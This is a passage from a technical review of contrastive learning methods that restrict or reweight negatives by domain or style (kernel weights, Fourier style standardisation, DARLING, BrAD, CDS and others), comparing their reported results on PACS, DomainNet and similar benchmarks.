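where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The loss for example $i$ is

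$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,\,y_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(x_i,\,y_i)/\tau} + (b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b} W_{ji}\, e^{s(x_i,\,y_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum estimates the average exponential for examples with the anchor's value of $z$, and multiplying it by $b-1$ makes it count as $b-1$ negatives. Ordinary InfoNCE gives every negative the same weight.

For example, suppose three people are aged 80, 78 and 30, and the kernel gives 1 for a person compared with themselves, 0.9 for the two older people and 0 for either of them with the 30-year-old. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the 80-year-old as anchor, the weights are 0.725 for the anchor's own second view, 0.225 for the 78-year-old and 0 for the 30-year-old. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.37, 0.28 and 0, so a larger $\lambda$ spreads the weight more evenly between similar examples.

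Same-domain contrast is a special case of the formula. If the kernel is 1 for two examples from the same domain and 0 otherwise, each of the $m$ examples from the anchor's domain gets a weight of $1/(m+\lambda)$, and all others get 0. If the kernel is so narrow that every example resembles only itself, all the weight goes to the positive, the similarities cancel, and the loss is constant. The encoder then learns nothing, so the kernel has to be wide enough to include some neighbours.

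Inverting the matrix takes a number of operations proportional to $b^3$. Tsai, Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because $b$ is only the batch size and training doesn't need gradients through the inverse.

The test data were 60,000 handwritten digits, each on a background of a random colour. A linear probe predicted the digit from the embeddings, and a second model predicted the colour. A larger colour error means that the embeddings contained less information about colour. The main alternative divided the colours into groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, and drew negatives from the anchor's group.

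| Method | Digit accuracy | Colour error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 84.1% ± 1.8 | 48.8 ± 4.5 |
| Negatives from the same colour group (10 groups) | 85.9% ± 0.4 | 64.9 ± 5.1 |
| Kernel weights | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 64.7 ± 3.9 |

Both conditional methods removed some colour information without lowering digit accuracy. The difference between them is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so the kernel's main advantage here is that it doesn't require choosing the number of groups. Tsai, Li and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 groups. More groups generally removed more colour information, but digit accuracy peaked at 10 groups and then declined. The colours were random and did not predict the digit, so the experiment did not test whether the method helps when a correlation between colour and digit no longer holds.

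### Giving a batch one style

Tsai, Li and colleagues note that the kernel method can't directly remove a bias that no variable in the dataset records. A collection of images from the web, for example, may mix photos, paintings and drawings without labelling them. Scalbert and colleagues use Batch Styles Standardization, which gives all images in a batch the same style instead of finding images that already share one.

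The method uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The amplitudes tend to carry intensity and texture, while the phases tend to carry the shapes that make an object recognisable. To standardise a batch, the program

1. computes the amplitudes and phases of every image,
2. picks one image at random as the source of the style,
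3. replaces the low-frequency amplitudes of every image, those of its broadest waves, with those of the chosen image, and
4. turns the altered amplitudes and original phases back into images.

The program replaces a random proportion of the amplitude, then repeats the procedure with a new style image for each further view of the batch. Cropping and rotation can still differ from image to image, but any colour change must be the same across the batch so that the images still share a style.

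With two views, the anchor has one style and its positive has the other, so detecting style raises the loss. Masks and queues, by contrast, only remove the reward for detecting style. Half the negatives share the anchor's style and half share the positive's, and standardisation keeps all 2,046 of them in a batch of 1,024.

This only works for style that the Fourier step can transfer. A pencil drawing with the amplitudes of a photo may still have thin outlines and empty areas, because the phases hold much of this information. Both views of the drawing keep these features, while photos in the batch lack them, so the encoder can still use them as a shortcut. Replacing the amplitudes can also remove content if texture helps identify the class.

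Scalbert and colleagues mainly compared their method with ordinary Fourier augmentation, which gives each image a style from a randomly chosen image, independently of the rest of the batch. They trained SimCLR on three styles of PACS without labels, fitted a classifier with some or all of the labels, and tested it on the fourth style. The table gives average accuracy over the four possible test styles.

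| Labels used | Independent styles | One style per view | DARLING | BrAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41.95% | 44.91% | 26.16% | 43.80% |
| 5% | 51.85% | 56.40% | 39.20% | 52.03% |
| 10% | 56.43% | 60.04% | 42.46% | 55.51% |
| 100% | 66.63% | 70.23% | 51.20% | Not reported |

The common style added 3 to 5 points to the average. The gain was largest on sketches, at 10 points with 5% of the labels, compared with 1 point on photos. On a 20-class subset of DomainNet, the average gain was 1.2 to 1.5 points. The comparison with BrAD is less direct because BrAD started from a network already trained on ImageNet's photos. With 1% of the labels, BrAD reached 61.8% on photos, while SimCLR with a common style reached 43.3%. CycleMAE, which reconstructs partly hidden images, also started from ImageNet and did better on average than SimCLR with a common style when it had 10% or all of the labels.

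Scalbert and colleagues ran a further experiment that separates the effect of changing styles from the effect of sharing them. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals for tumour detection, training on three hospitals and testing on another. The figures are averages over ten runs, with the linear classifier trained using all the training labels.

| Changes to colour | Fourier style | Accuracy |
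|---|---|---|
| Separate for each image | None | 65.06% |
| Shared across the batch | None | 68.53% |
| Separate for each image | Separate for each image | 93.44% |
| Shared across the batch | Shared across the batch | 95.00% |

Random Fourier styles raised accuracy by 28 points over ordinary SimCLR, and sharing the style added less than 2, so augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in this case. The small gain from sharing appeared at every amount of labelled data and in two other training methods. Sharing mattered more for reducing domain information. Scalbert and colleagues examined each image's nearest neighbours in embedding space and found that independent styles only slightly reduced the proportion from the same hospital, while shared styles reduced it much more.

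The two other methods, SwAV and MSN, assign images to learned groups instead of comparing anchors with individual negatives. A mask or a queue would therefore have no negatives to act on, but standardisation can still give the images a shared style. Standardisation thus works with more methods than a restriction on negatives does, although it is limited to images.

### Matching examples by an inferred variable

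A different way to manage without domain labels is to infer the style of each example and build batches from examples that match. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, do this for methods with and without negatives. They treat each anchor as a class of its own and assume that its positive depends on the anchor and on a hidden variable $s$, such as a background or drawing style. In ordinary data $s$ may be correlated with the anchor, which makes it a shortcut. They want batches in which the two are independent, so that

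$$p(x^+, a, s) = p(x^+ \mid a, s)\,p(a)\,p(s)$$

where $x^+$ is the positive and $a$ the anchor.

They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the input from them. It provides an estimate of $s$ for each pair and of how likely each anchor is to occur with each value of $s$. For every pair they then calculate a list of probabilities, one for each anchor $a_j$ in the dataset:

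$$m_j(s) = \frac{p(s \mid a_j)}{\sum_k p(s \mid a_k)}$$

This is a version of the propensity score, which researchers use in medical studies without random assignment. In those studies, the score is the probability that a patient with certain characteristics receives a treatment. Comparing treated and untreated patients with equal scores reduces the bias from those characteristics. In contrastive training, the score describes which anchors tend to occur with a given style. The program picks one pair at random and fills the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to that pair's score.

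If $s$ recorded only whether an image was a photo or a sketch, all photos would share one score and all sketches another, so the method would produce single-domain batches. With a richer $s$, it can match images on lighting, background or anything else the autoencoder captures. The batches are still more uniform than random ones, so they can cause the same mismatch in batch normalisation.

Qiang and colleagues prove that a model trained on such batches has the lowest possible worst-case loss if the possible environments are varied enough. The proof assumes that the positive contains enough information to recover both the anchor and $s$. The batches are independent only if the matches are exact, and exact matches are rare in real data. The method also assumes that $s$ contains nothing the later task needs and that, given the anchor, its distribution belongs to a particular mathematical family.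 Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is strong and that they have not proved that the autoencoder finds the spurious variable without it.

They tested the batches with several training methods. The results below are for SimCLR.

| Test | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| PACS paintings, after training on the other three styles | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% |
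| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits with the colour scheme reversed | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| ImageNet-100, no change of domain | 70.15% | 73.32% |

In Waterbirds, most water birds appear on water backgrounds and most land birds on land, and the test changes this pairing. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. On the coloured digits, accuracy almost doubled but remained low for a task with ten classes, so the encoder probably still relied heavily on colour. The PACS figure is not comparable with Scalbert and colleagues' results because the two teams used different training and evaluation procedures.

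The 3-point gain on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, complicates the explanation because the test images come from the same source as the training images. The gain on unseen paintings was 5 points. Weaker reliance on backgrounds might explain both gains, but matched batches also contain harder negatives, which can improve contrastive learning for other reasons. Qiang and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder itself was responsible by starting SimCLR from its weights. This gave 68.7%, slightly less than ordinary SimCLR, so the additional network alone does not explain the improvement. They did not compare their batches with ones chosen only for hard negatives.

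The amount of computation may be a greater obstacle in practice. The paper that proposes matching the scores estimates that calculating and matching them takes work proportional to the square of the number of training examples, which is about 1.4 trillion for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Standardising a batch, by contrast, requires only a Fourier transform of each image in it.

### Clustering into inferred domains

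Clustering is simpler than matching on propensity scores. A program can describe each image by its colours and textures, or by an embedding from an existing network, and group the images with k-means. The groups serve as domain labels for a mask, a queue or single-domain batches. Clustering needs to run only once, before training, and it avoids comparing every pair of images.

Tsai, Li and colleagues' results with coloured digits show that rough groups can be enough, but their algorithm grouped known colours and didn't have to discover that colour was the relevant variable. Grouping also loses detail. Tsai, Li and colleagues also used 312 attributes of bird photos to choose positives, so that the encoder would record those attributes. There was about one photo on average for each combination of attributes, so strict matching was impossible. Kernel weights gave 29.9% accuracy in recognising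 200 species, compared with 20.6% for clusters and 14.1% for ordinary InfoNCE.

A more serious difficulty is that an algorithm without labels cannot tell style from content. If it puts dogs in one group and elephants in another, every negative for a dog is another dog. Training then doesn't reward the encoder for telling dogs from elephants, and the restriction removes information that the later task needs. Matching on an inferred $s$ has the same weakness if the autoencoder stores the animal's shape in $s$. Batch Styles Standardization avoids this problem because it doesn't sort images into groups, but it relies on the assumption that amplitudes carry style and phases carry content. Researchers with even a small labelled sample can check the groups before training by counting the classes in each one.

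## Does it help when the images have no class labels?

Several teams have trained encoders on unlabelled images using negatives from the anchor's own domain. These encoders usually did better on other domains than encoders trained with negatives pooled across domains, but sometimes by only a point or two, and most of the methods changed other things at the same time. Methods that also link images across domains have gained more.

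### Matching images between two domains

Kim, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-domain Self-supervised Learning for Domain Adaptation with Few Source Labels*, combined same-domain negatives with cross-domain links in a domain adaptation method called CDS. The source domain has a few labelled images and the target domain has none. The encoder first trains on unlabelled images from both domains, so the results don't show how well it would handle an entirely new one.

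CDS keeps one memory bank per domain, which stores an embedding $v_k$ for every image $k$. Let $f_i$ be the current embedding of image $i$, $D_i$ the set of images in its domain and $B$ the batch. The in-domain loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot f_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in D_i}e^{v_k\cdot f_i/\tau}}$$

The loss is InfoNCE, with the image's own stored embedding as the positive and every other image in the domain as a negative. After each step, the program averages the stored embedding with the new one.

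The cross-domain loss compares the image with the bank of the other domain, $D'_i$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{v_j\cdot f_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in D'_i}e^{v_k\cdot f_i/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_{j\in D'_i}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the matching probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one image. For example, if a dog photo matches three sketches with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09. If training changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.39. The photo has moved towards one sketch and away from the other two, so CDS still pushes some images from different domains apart. Accuracy rose when Kim and colleagues included more of these non-matching images. CDS minimises the sum of the two losses.

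The in-domain loss alone would let each domain's embeddings rotate separately. The cross-domain loss ties the domains together, but it is equally low whichever sketch an image is confidently matched to. If the most similar sketch shows an elephant and the image doesn't, training strengthens the wrong match. The method therefore needs embeddings that are roughly aligned across domains from the start. CDS starts from a network trained on ImageNet, which probably provides this alignment.

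Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on labelled source images and tested it on the target domain, using two collections of object images. In Office, the source images came from a DSLR camera and the target images from Amazon. In Office-Home, the source was real-world images and the target was clip art.

| Training after ImageNet | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.6% |
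| Pooled contrast | 63.8% | 42.9% |
| Pooled contrast with an adversarial domain classifier | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| CDS | 71.5% | 53.6% |

An adversarial domain classifier is a second network trained to identify the domain from the embeddings, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. Adding one to pooled contrast slightly improved accuracy on Office-Home but reduced it on Office. CDS beat pooled contrast by 7.7 and 10.7 points, but these gains come from its two losses together.

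A separate experiment compared pooled contrast, the in-domain loss, the cross-domain loss, and the two losses together. Switching from pooled to in-domain contrast raised accuracy, and using both losses gave the best result. Kim and colleagues published this comparison as a graph without numerical values, so it supports restricting negatives to the same domain but doesn't show precisely how much this helps.

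CDS helped most when labels were scarce. In the Office test with one labelled image per class, a classifier trained only on the source labels averaged 38.5% accuracy over three runs when it started from ImageNet weights and 54.8% when it started from CDS weights. When every source image in Office-Home had a label, CDS still improved three domain adaptation methods by 1.6 to 5.7 points.

### How DARLING works

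Zhang and colleagues tested same-domain negatives in a task they call unsupervised domain generalization. An encoder first trains on images with domain labels but no class labels, then a classifier learns from labelled images, and the test uses domains the encoder has never seen. Their method, DARLING, differs in two ways from simply restricting negatives to the same domain.

The first difference is that it allows for images that resemble more than one domain. A small side network uses features from the encoder's early layers to predict which domain the anchor comes from. It gives a probability $w_d$ to each domain $d$. Its training signal stays within the side network, so it doesn't teach the encoder to detect domains. The program then calculates how easily the encoder picks out the positive among each domain's negatives, $Q_d$, and averages the results with these probabilities as weights:

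$$\pi_d = \frac{e^{s(a,\,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,\,p)/\tau} + \sum_{q\in Q_d}e^{s(a,\,q)/\tau}}, \qquad \ell = -\log\sum_d w_d\,\pi_d$$

For example, the side network might give a realistic painting a 0.7 probability of being a painting and a 0.3 probability of being a photo. If the encoder assigns the positive a probability of 0.5 among paintings and 0.6 among photos, the weighted average is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. Sketches have a weight of zero, so they do not affect the loss.

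If the side network predicted every image's domain with certainty, this loss would be the same as strict same-domain contrast. The network trains on the true domain labels, so DARLING gets closer to the strict version as the network's predictions improve. The weights matter only for images whose domain is hard to recognise from simple features.

The second difference is that the negatives are not embeddings of particular images. They are vectors that training adjusts directly. At each step, the encoder changes to lower the loss and the negatives change to raise it. For this update, DARLING uses the true domain labels, so an anchor affects only the negatives of its own domain. With $N$ anchors in the batch, the gradient for negative $q_k$ is

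$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_k} = \frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_{n} s_{nk}\,f_n$$

where the sum covers the anchors from the negative's domain, $f_n$ is an anchor's embedding, and $s_{nk}$ is the share of the InfoNCE denominator that the negative contributes for that anchor. Each negative therefore moves towards anchors from its own domain, and most strongly towards those it already resembles.

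These adversarial negatives stay hard as the encoder improves. They also stay up to date for rare domains, unlike the negatives in ordinary queues. But hard negatives can improve contrastive learning for reasons unrelated to domains, so they make DARLING's results more difficult to interpret.

### How DARLING performed

The main experiment used 20 classes from DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from random weights on 19,102 paintings, real photos and sketches. They then trained only a linear classifier when using 1% or 5% of the labels, and adjusted the whole network when using 10% or 100%. They tested it on clipart, infographics and quick drawings. MoCo V2 and SimCLR V2, both from 2020, are improved versions of MoCo and SimCLR that use pooled negatives. The table gives the accuracy over all test images, averaged over three runs.

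| Labels used | No pretraining | MoCo V2 | SimCLR V2 | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.75% | 10.05% | 11.80% | 13.29% |
| 5% | 6.81% | 14.56% | 17.32% | 18.73% |
| 10% | 9.36% | 15.92% | 19.45% | 21.08% |
| 100% | 27.19% | 33.76% | 37.47% | 41.19% |

DARLING came first in every row, but more than half of the test images are quick drawings, so they strongly affect these figures. With 1% of the labels, DARLING reached 12.65% on quick drawings and SimCLR V2 reached 5.29%, barely better than guessing among 20 classes. SimCLR V2 was about five points better on both clipart and infographics. If each domain counts equally, SimCLR V2 does better at this label fraction, with 14.74% against DARLING's 13.93%.

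Zhang and colleagues also swapped the training and test domains. DARLING again had the highest overall accuracy of the three pretraining methods at every label fraction. With all the labels, it scored 57.91%, compared with 55.71% for SimCLR V2 and 50.66% for MoCo V2.

On PACS, DARLING and SimCLR V2 were close. DARLING led by 0.2 points with 1% of the labels, 0.8 with 10% and 1.1 with all of them. SimCLR V2 led by 1.5 points with 5% of the labels (40.68% to 39.20%), mainly because it was 10 points better on photos. One version of the paper gives this fraction as 15%, but its text and the tables in later papers give 5%.

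DARLING beat MoCo V2 on PACS by much more, between 4 and 10 points. MoCo V2 is the more informative comparison because DARLING builds on the MoCo loss, while SimCLR V2 differs from DARLING in other ways too. The small lead over SimCLR V2 shows that such differences between pooled methods can matter as much as where the negatives come from.

In another experiment, the unlabelled images showed different classes from the 20 the classifier later had to recognise. With 40 other classes, DARLING reached 44.20% overall, only 0.4 points more than SimCLR V2. With 100 other classes, it reached 52.19%, a lead of 5.7 points. It also beat starting from ImageNet weights, although it used less than a tenth as many images. The larger set had more images as well as more classes, so the experiment does not show which of the two increased the lead.

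The remaining tests used CIFAR, a collection of small photos, and treated each type of image damage, such as fog, blur or noise, as a separate domain. In three experiments, DARLING beat SimCLR V2 by averages of 2.7, 0.2 and 2.1 points.

### How much comes from the restriction?

To find out which parts of DARLING mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed some of them in the experiment with 100 other classes.

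| Version | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss with pooled negatives | 43.67% |
| Same-domain negatives, without predicted domain weights | 49.57% |
| Full method | 52.19% |

The middle version seems to keep the adversarial negatives, since Zhang and colleagues credit its improvement to "the adversarially generated domain specific negative samples". The 5.9-point gain could therefore come from those negatives, from the restriction or from both together.

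Their comparison with AdCo helps to separate these explanations. They took the idea of adversarial negatives from AdCo, but AdCo pools its negatives. In the same experiment, AdCo reached 43.77% and MoCo V2 43.71%. Adversarial negatives without the restriction therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that the restriction accounts for much of the 5.9 points.

This evidence is indirect. AdCo may differ from DARLING in other details, and adversarial negatives may work better within a single domain. Adversarial negatives also helped on pooled data in one case, when AdCo beat MoCo V2 by 3.7 points on the swapped DomainNet test with all labels. A version of DARLING with ordinary queues for each domain would have tested this directly.

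The predicted weights added another 2.6 points, so some comparison with similar domains seems better than none. Lewis and colleagues also found that graded weights did better than a strict restriction in a test with coloured digits. DARLING's lead over SimCLR V2 was much smaller with 40 classes than with 100, so its components may also contribute less in other experiments.

### Edge drawings as a bridge between domains

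Harary, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Generalization by Learning a Bridge Across Domains*, tested separate queues without adversarial negatives. Their method, BrAD, links every real domain to an artificial domain of edge drawings. A photo and a sketch of a dog look different, but drawings of their edges may look alike. Training each image's embedding to be similar to that of its own edge drawing should therefore also bring the embeddings of the photo and the sketch closer together.

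The method extends MoCo V2. For each training domain, an image-to-image network converts pictures into edge drawings. One part of the loss keeps these drawings close to the output of an edge detector, and an adversarial classifier makes it difficult to tell which domain a drawing came from. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two crops of an image from domain $n$, and $\Psi_n(x)$ the edge drawing of a crop. The contrastive loss is

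$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\left(x_1,\, \Psi_n(x_2),\, Q_n\right) + \ell\left(\Psi_n(x_1),\, x_2,\, Q_n\right)$$

where $\ell$ is InfoNCE for an anchor, a positive and a queue of negatives. The queue $Q_n$ contains only images from domain $n$ and their edge drawings. The negatives for a dog photo are therefore other photos and drawings made from other photos. Since the positive is a drawing and some of the negatives are photos, detecting this difference in style raises the loss. After training, the researchers keep only the encoder and discard the networks that make the drawings.

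Harary and colleagues measured what each part contributed on a domain adaptation task from DomainNet, with one or three labelled source images per class. They classified each target image by its nearest labelled neighbours in embedding space. The table averages results over seven pairs of domains, and all encoders started from random weights.

| Method | One label per class | Three labels per class |
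|---|---|---|
| MoCo V2 with a single queue | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial domain classifier added | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| Separate queue per domain added | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| Both added | 20.6% | 27.9% |
| Both, with drawings from a fixed edge detector | 31.5% | 39.8% |
| Both, with learned edge drawings | 34.3% | 42.1% |

Separate queues alone raised accuracy by 4.2 points with one label per class and by 0.4 with three. This is the clearest published estimate of the restriction's effect in these experiments, because both cases use ordinary stored negatives and the queues are the only stated change. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one dataset and a task in which the encoder trains on images from the target domain.

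The benefit of separate queues also depended on the rest of the method. With three labels per class and an adversarial domain classifier, they added 5.9 points instead of 0.4. The classifier helped little by itself, perhaps because a single pooled queue still rewarded the encoder for detecting domains. The edge drawings contributed more than either the separate queues or the classifier. A fixed edge detector added 10.9 and 11.9 points, and learning the drawings added another 2 to 3.

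Using edges as the bridge leaves out colour and much of the texture, both of which can help identify some classes. The learned drawings keep some useful texture, such as the spots on a giraffe, and the queues help the encoder retain colour because it must also distinguish photos from one another. Harary and colleagues still list the weaker role of colour as one of their method's limitations.

### Neighbours from other domains

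Another way to link domains is to find images that probably show the same class and treat them as positives. Liu, Wang and colleagues used this approach in *Promoting Semantic Connectivity*, a 2023 conference paper, and criticised DARLING's focus on negatives. They argue that negatives mainly prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every image the same embedding, so choosing them more carefully can bring only limited gains. Their method keeps SimCLR's pooled negatives and changes the positives.

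It begins with stronger augmentation, using 14 kinds of alteration so that two views of an image have less style in common. It then looks for neighbours in the batch. The difficulty is that the sketch closest to a dog photo may show another animal with a similar outline, so the method checks each match. For a dog photo, the program

1. finds the most similar photo in the batch,
2. finds the most similar image from another domain for each of the two photos, and
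3. accepts that image as a positive if both searches give the same result.

If they differ, the program sets aside the closest image from the other domains and looks for an image that is the next closest to the dog photo and also the closest to the one it set aside. If this fails too, the dog photo gets no cross-domain positive in that step. When there is a match, the program also uses the photo nearest to that match as a further positive, which tends to add more variety than the photo closest to the dog photo would. Because early embeddings are unreliable, the method starts using neighbours only after a set number of passes through the data.

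For a cross-domain neighbour with embedding $r$, the additional loss is

$$\ell_{\text{neighbour}} = -\log\frac{e^{r\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{r\cdot z_j^{+}/\tau}}$$

where $z_i^{+}$ is the second view of the original image and the sum covers the second views of all images in the batch. Suppose the original image is a dog photo and the neighbour is a dog sketch. The neighbour's positive is then a photo, while the negatives include other sketches, so cross-domain positives can discourage style even when the negatives are pooled. They also pull the domains together, which same-domain negatives cannot do.

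Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on PACS, using 5% of the labels and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.42% |
| Stronger augmentation added | 44.27% |
| Checked cross-domain neighbours added | 54.73% |
| Same-domain neighbours added | 55.82% |

Without same-domain neighbours, accepting the closest cross-domain image unchecked gave 51.60% accuracy, about 3 points less than checking the match. Using true class labels to choose the positives gave 60.43%, so mistaken or missing matches still lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points. The share of correct matches rose from about 20% early in training to 74% at the end. Considering more candidates introduced more errors, and accuracy fell from 55.82% with one candidate to 52.76% with eight.

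Stronger augmentation alone added 7.9 points and needs no domain labels, so it is a sensible first step for anyone considering a restriction on negatives. The experiments don't show whether the restriction would still help when combined with strong augmentation and cross-domain positives, because all the versions in the table use pooled negatives.

### Results on the same benchmark

Harary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both followed Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, with the same network, classes and number of passes through the data. The table compares their results. Each PACS figure is an average over the four possible test styles. Each DomainNet figure is an average over all six styles, each tested with an encoder trained on three others.

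| Method | Negatives | PACS, 1% of labels | PACS, 5% | PACS, 10% | DomainNet, 1% | DomainNet, 5% | DomainNet, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo V2 | Pooled | 21.87% | 30.56% | 32.14% | 12.90% | 19.79% | 23.05% |
| AdCo | Pooled, adversarial | 22.39% | 31.18% | 32.78% | 13.15% | 20.94% | 23.78% |
| SimCLR V2 | Pooled | 25.93% | 40.68% | 41.64% | 16.55% | 22.54% | 25.84% |
| DARLING | Weighted towards the anchor's domain | 26.16% | 39.20% | 42.47% | 16.53% | 24.83% | 26.95% |
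| BrAD | Anchor's domain | 43.81% | 52.03% | 55.51% | 27.45% | 37.84% | 41.10% |
| Dual nearest neighbours | Pooled | 55.82% | 62.89% | 65.20% | 40.56% | 47.06% | 48.91% |

Liu and colleagues' method, dual nearest neighbours, uses pooled negatives and leads in every column, so good results don't require restricting the negatives. BrAD comes second and combines the restriction with a link between domains. DARLING, which has no such link, performs about as well as SimCLR V2.

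Two differences make the comparison less exact. With 10% of the labels, BrAD and dual nearest neighbours trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, while the other methods fine-tuned the whole network. Scalbert and colleagues also report that BrAD started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped it. In BrAD's own domain adaptation experiments with one label per class, starting from these weights raised accuracy from 34.3% to 44.1%. This could explain part of BrAD's lead over DARLING, but not why dual nearest neighbours outperformed BrAD.

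### Reconstruction without negatives

*Domain Invariant Masked Autoencoders for Self-supervised Learning from Multi-domains* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiMAE, a method that learns without comparing images with each other. It extends the masked autoencoder, which hides much of an image and trains a network to reconstruct the missing parts.

DiMAE first changes an image's style. It mixes the image's Fourier amplitudes with those of one image from each of the other domains, keeps the original phases, and blends the results. An encoder then processes the visible parts of the altered image, and a second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the hidden parts in their original style. Each domain has its own decoder. The loss is the squared difference between the reconstructed and original pixels.

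The separate decoders play a similar role to same-domain negatives. A decoder that handles only sketches can learn what sketches generally look like, so the encoder doesn't need to pass on that information. With a single decoder for all domains, the encoder would have to indicate which style to use. Yang and colleagues found that a single decoder did not produce domain-invariant features (ones that stay the same across domains).

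They also found that the style change must not alter an image's content. Mixup, which blends two whole images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, both alter content, and replacing the Fourier method with either lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

With 1% of the PACS labels and a linear classifier, DiMAE beat the best earlier method in its comparison by 8.07 points. When Yang and colleagues used all the labels and fine-tuned the whole network, the gains were 13.24 points on PACS and 9.87 on DomainNet. These gains may partly reflect the architecture, because DiMAE's encoder is a vision transformer and the benchmark table used a ResNet-18. The results still show that an encoder can learn across domains without negatives.

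### More recent work

Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always with the same initial weights. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) uses PACS and DomainNet with the same label fractions. In its final stage, it trains only a linear classifier with 1% or 5% of the labels, and the whole network with 10% or 100%. Its main results start from ImageNet weights, so they are not directly comparable with those of encoders trained from random weights. It includes training without ImageNet weights as an additional comparison on DomainNet.

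*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) adds a contrastive loss to a pretrained network and takes positives from other domains. Using positives made from the same image instead distorted the embeddings and reduced performance. The method has access to class labels, so it doesn't have to search other domains for likely matches.

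## When class labels exist, should positives also come from one domain?

When class labels determine the positives, researchers who restrict negatives to the anchor's domain can restrict the positives to it too. In this strict form of same-domain contrast, the positives for a dog photo are other dog photos. A looser form restricts only the negatives, so the positives also include dog sketches and cartoons.

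If positives only have to share a class, the loss penalises encoding style whenever the positive comes from another domain. It also pulls the domains together, whereas requiring positives to share a domain too lets each domain's embeddings rotate separately.

One advantage of the strict form is that the encoder doesn't have to give images from different domains similar embeddings. A photo and a pencil sketch of a dog share an outline but not colour or fur, so an encoder forced to match them may discard features that help it recognise dogs in photos. Leaving the domains unaligned also matters less here than in training without labels, because most of the methods below train an ordinary classifier alongside the contrastive loss, using labelled images from all the training domains. The classifier can label both dog photos and dog sketches correctly only if the encoder puts them on the same side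 of its boundaries.

### How the choice of pairs affects style

A small calculation shows how much each choice rewards or penalises style early in training. Suppose an encoder has learned nothing about content but has begun to detect style, which adds a small amount $x$ to $s/\tau$ for any two examples from the same domain. Let $f$ be the fraction of the anchor's positives that come from its own domain, and $g$ the same fraction among all the examples in the comparison, positives and negatives together. Khosla and colleagues' supervised loss averages InfoNCE over the positives, so apart from a constant it equals

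$$\ell(x) = \log\left(g\,e^{x} + 1 - g\right) - f x$$

Its slope at $x = 0$ is $g - f$. A negative slope means that detecting style lowers the loss.

The table gives the average slope for two invented datasets. The balanced one has three domains of equal size and seven classes that are equally common in each domain. The skewed one is the collection from the first section, where 90% of the dogs are in photos and 90% of the elephants are in sketches.

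| Positives from | Negatives from | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All domains | 0 | −0.32 |
| All domains | Anchor's domain | +0.44 | +0.05 |
| Anchor's domain | Anchor's domain | 0 | 0 |
| Other domains only | Anchor's domain | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Anchor's domain | All domains | −0.63 | −0.44 |

On balanced data, ordinary supervised contrast (the top row) gives the model no net incentive to encode style. Encoding style helps separate the anchor from negatives in other domains, but it makes positives from other domains harder to match by the same amount. When class and domain are correlated, most positives share the anchor's style, so encoding style lowers the loss. Restricting negatives to the anchor's domain should therefore help most on such data.

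The strict form removes the reward in both cases without adding a penalty. Taking positives from the anchor's domain and negatives from everywhere is the worst combination. These slopes apply only at the start of training. The balance changes once the encoder can recognise content.

### Positives from every domain

Jeon, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, use the looser form. For anchor $i$, let $P(i)$ be all other examples of its class, whatever their domain, and $D(i)$ all other examples from its domain, whatever their class. With embeddings $z$ scaled to length 1, the loss is

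$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in P(i)\,\cup\,D(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, the denominator of the loss sums over every other example in the batch. Here it leaves out examples that differ from the anchor in both class and domain. The loss still compares a dog photo with dog sketches and elephant photos, but not with elephant sketches.

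Their batches contain 42 images from each of three domains, plus an altered copy of each image's features, for a total of 252 examples. If the seven PACS classes were equally common and each copy kept its original's domain label, an anchor would have 35 positives and 216 possible negatives. The loss would keep the 72 negatives from the anchor's domain and drop the other 144.

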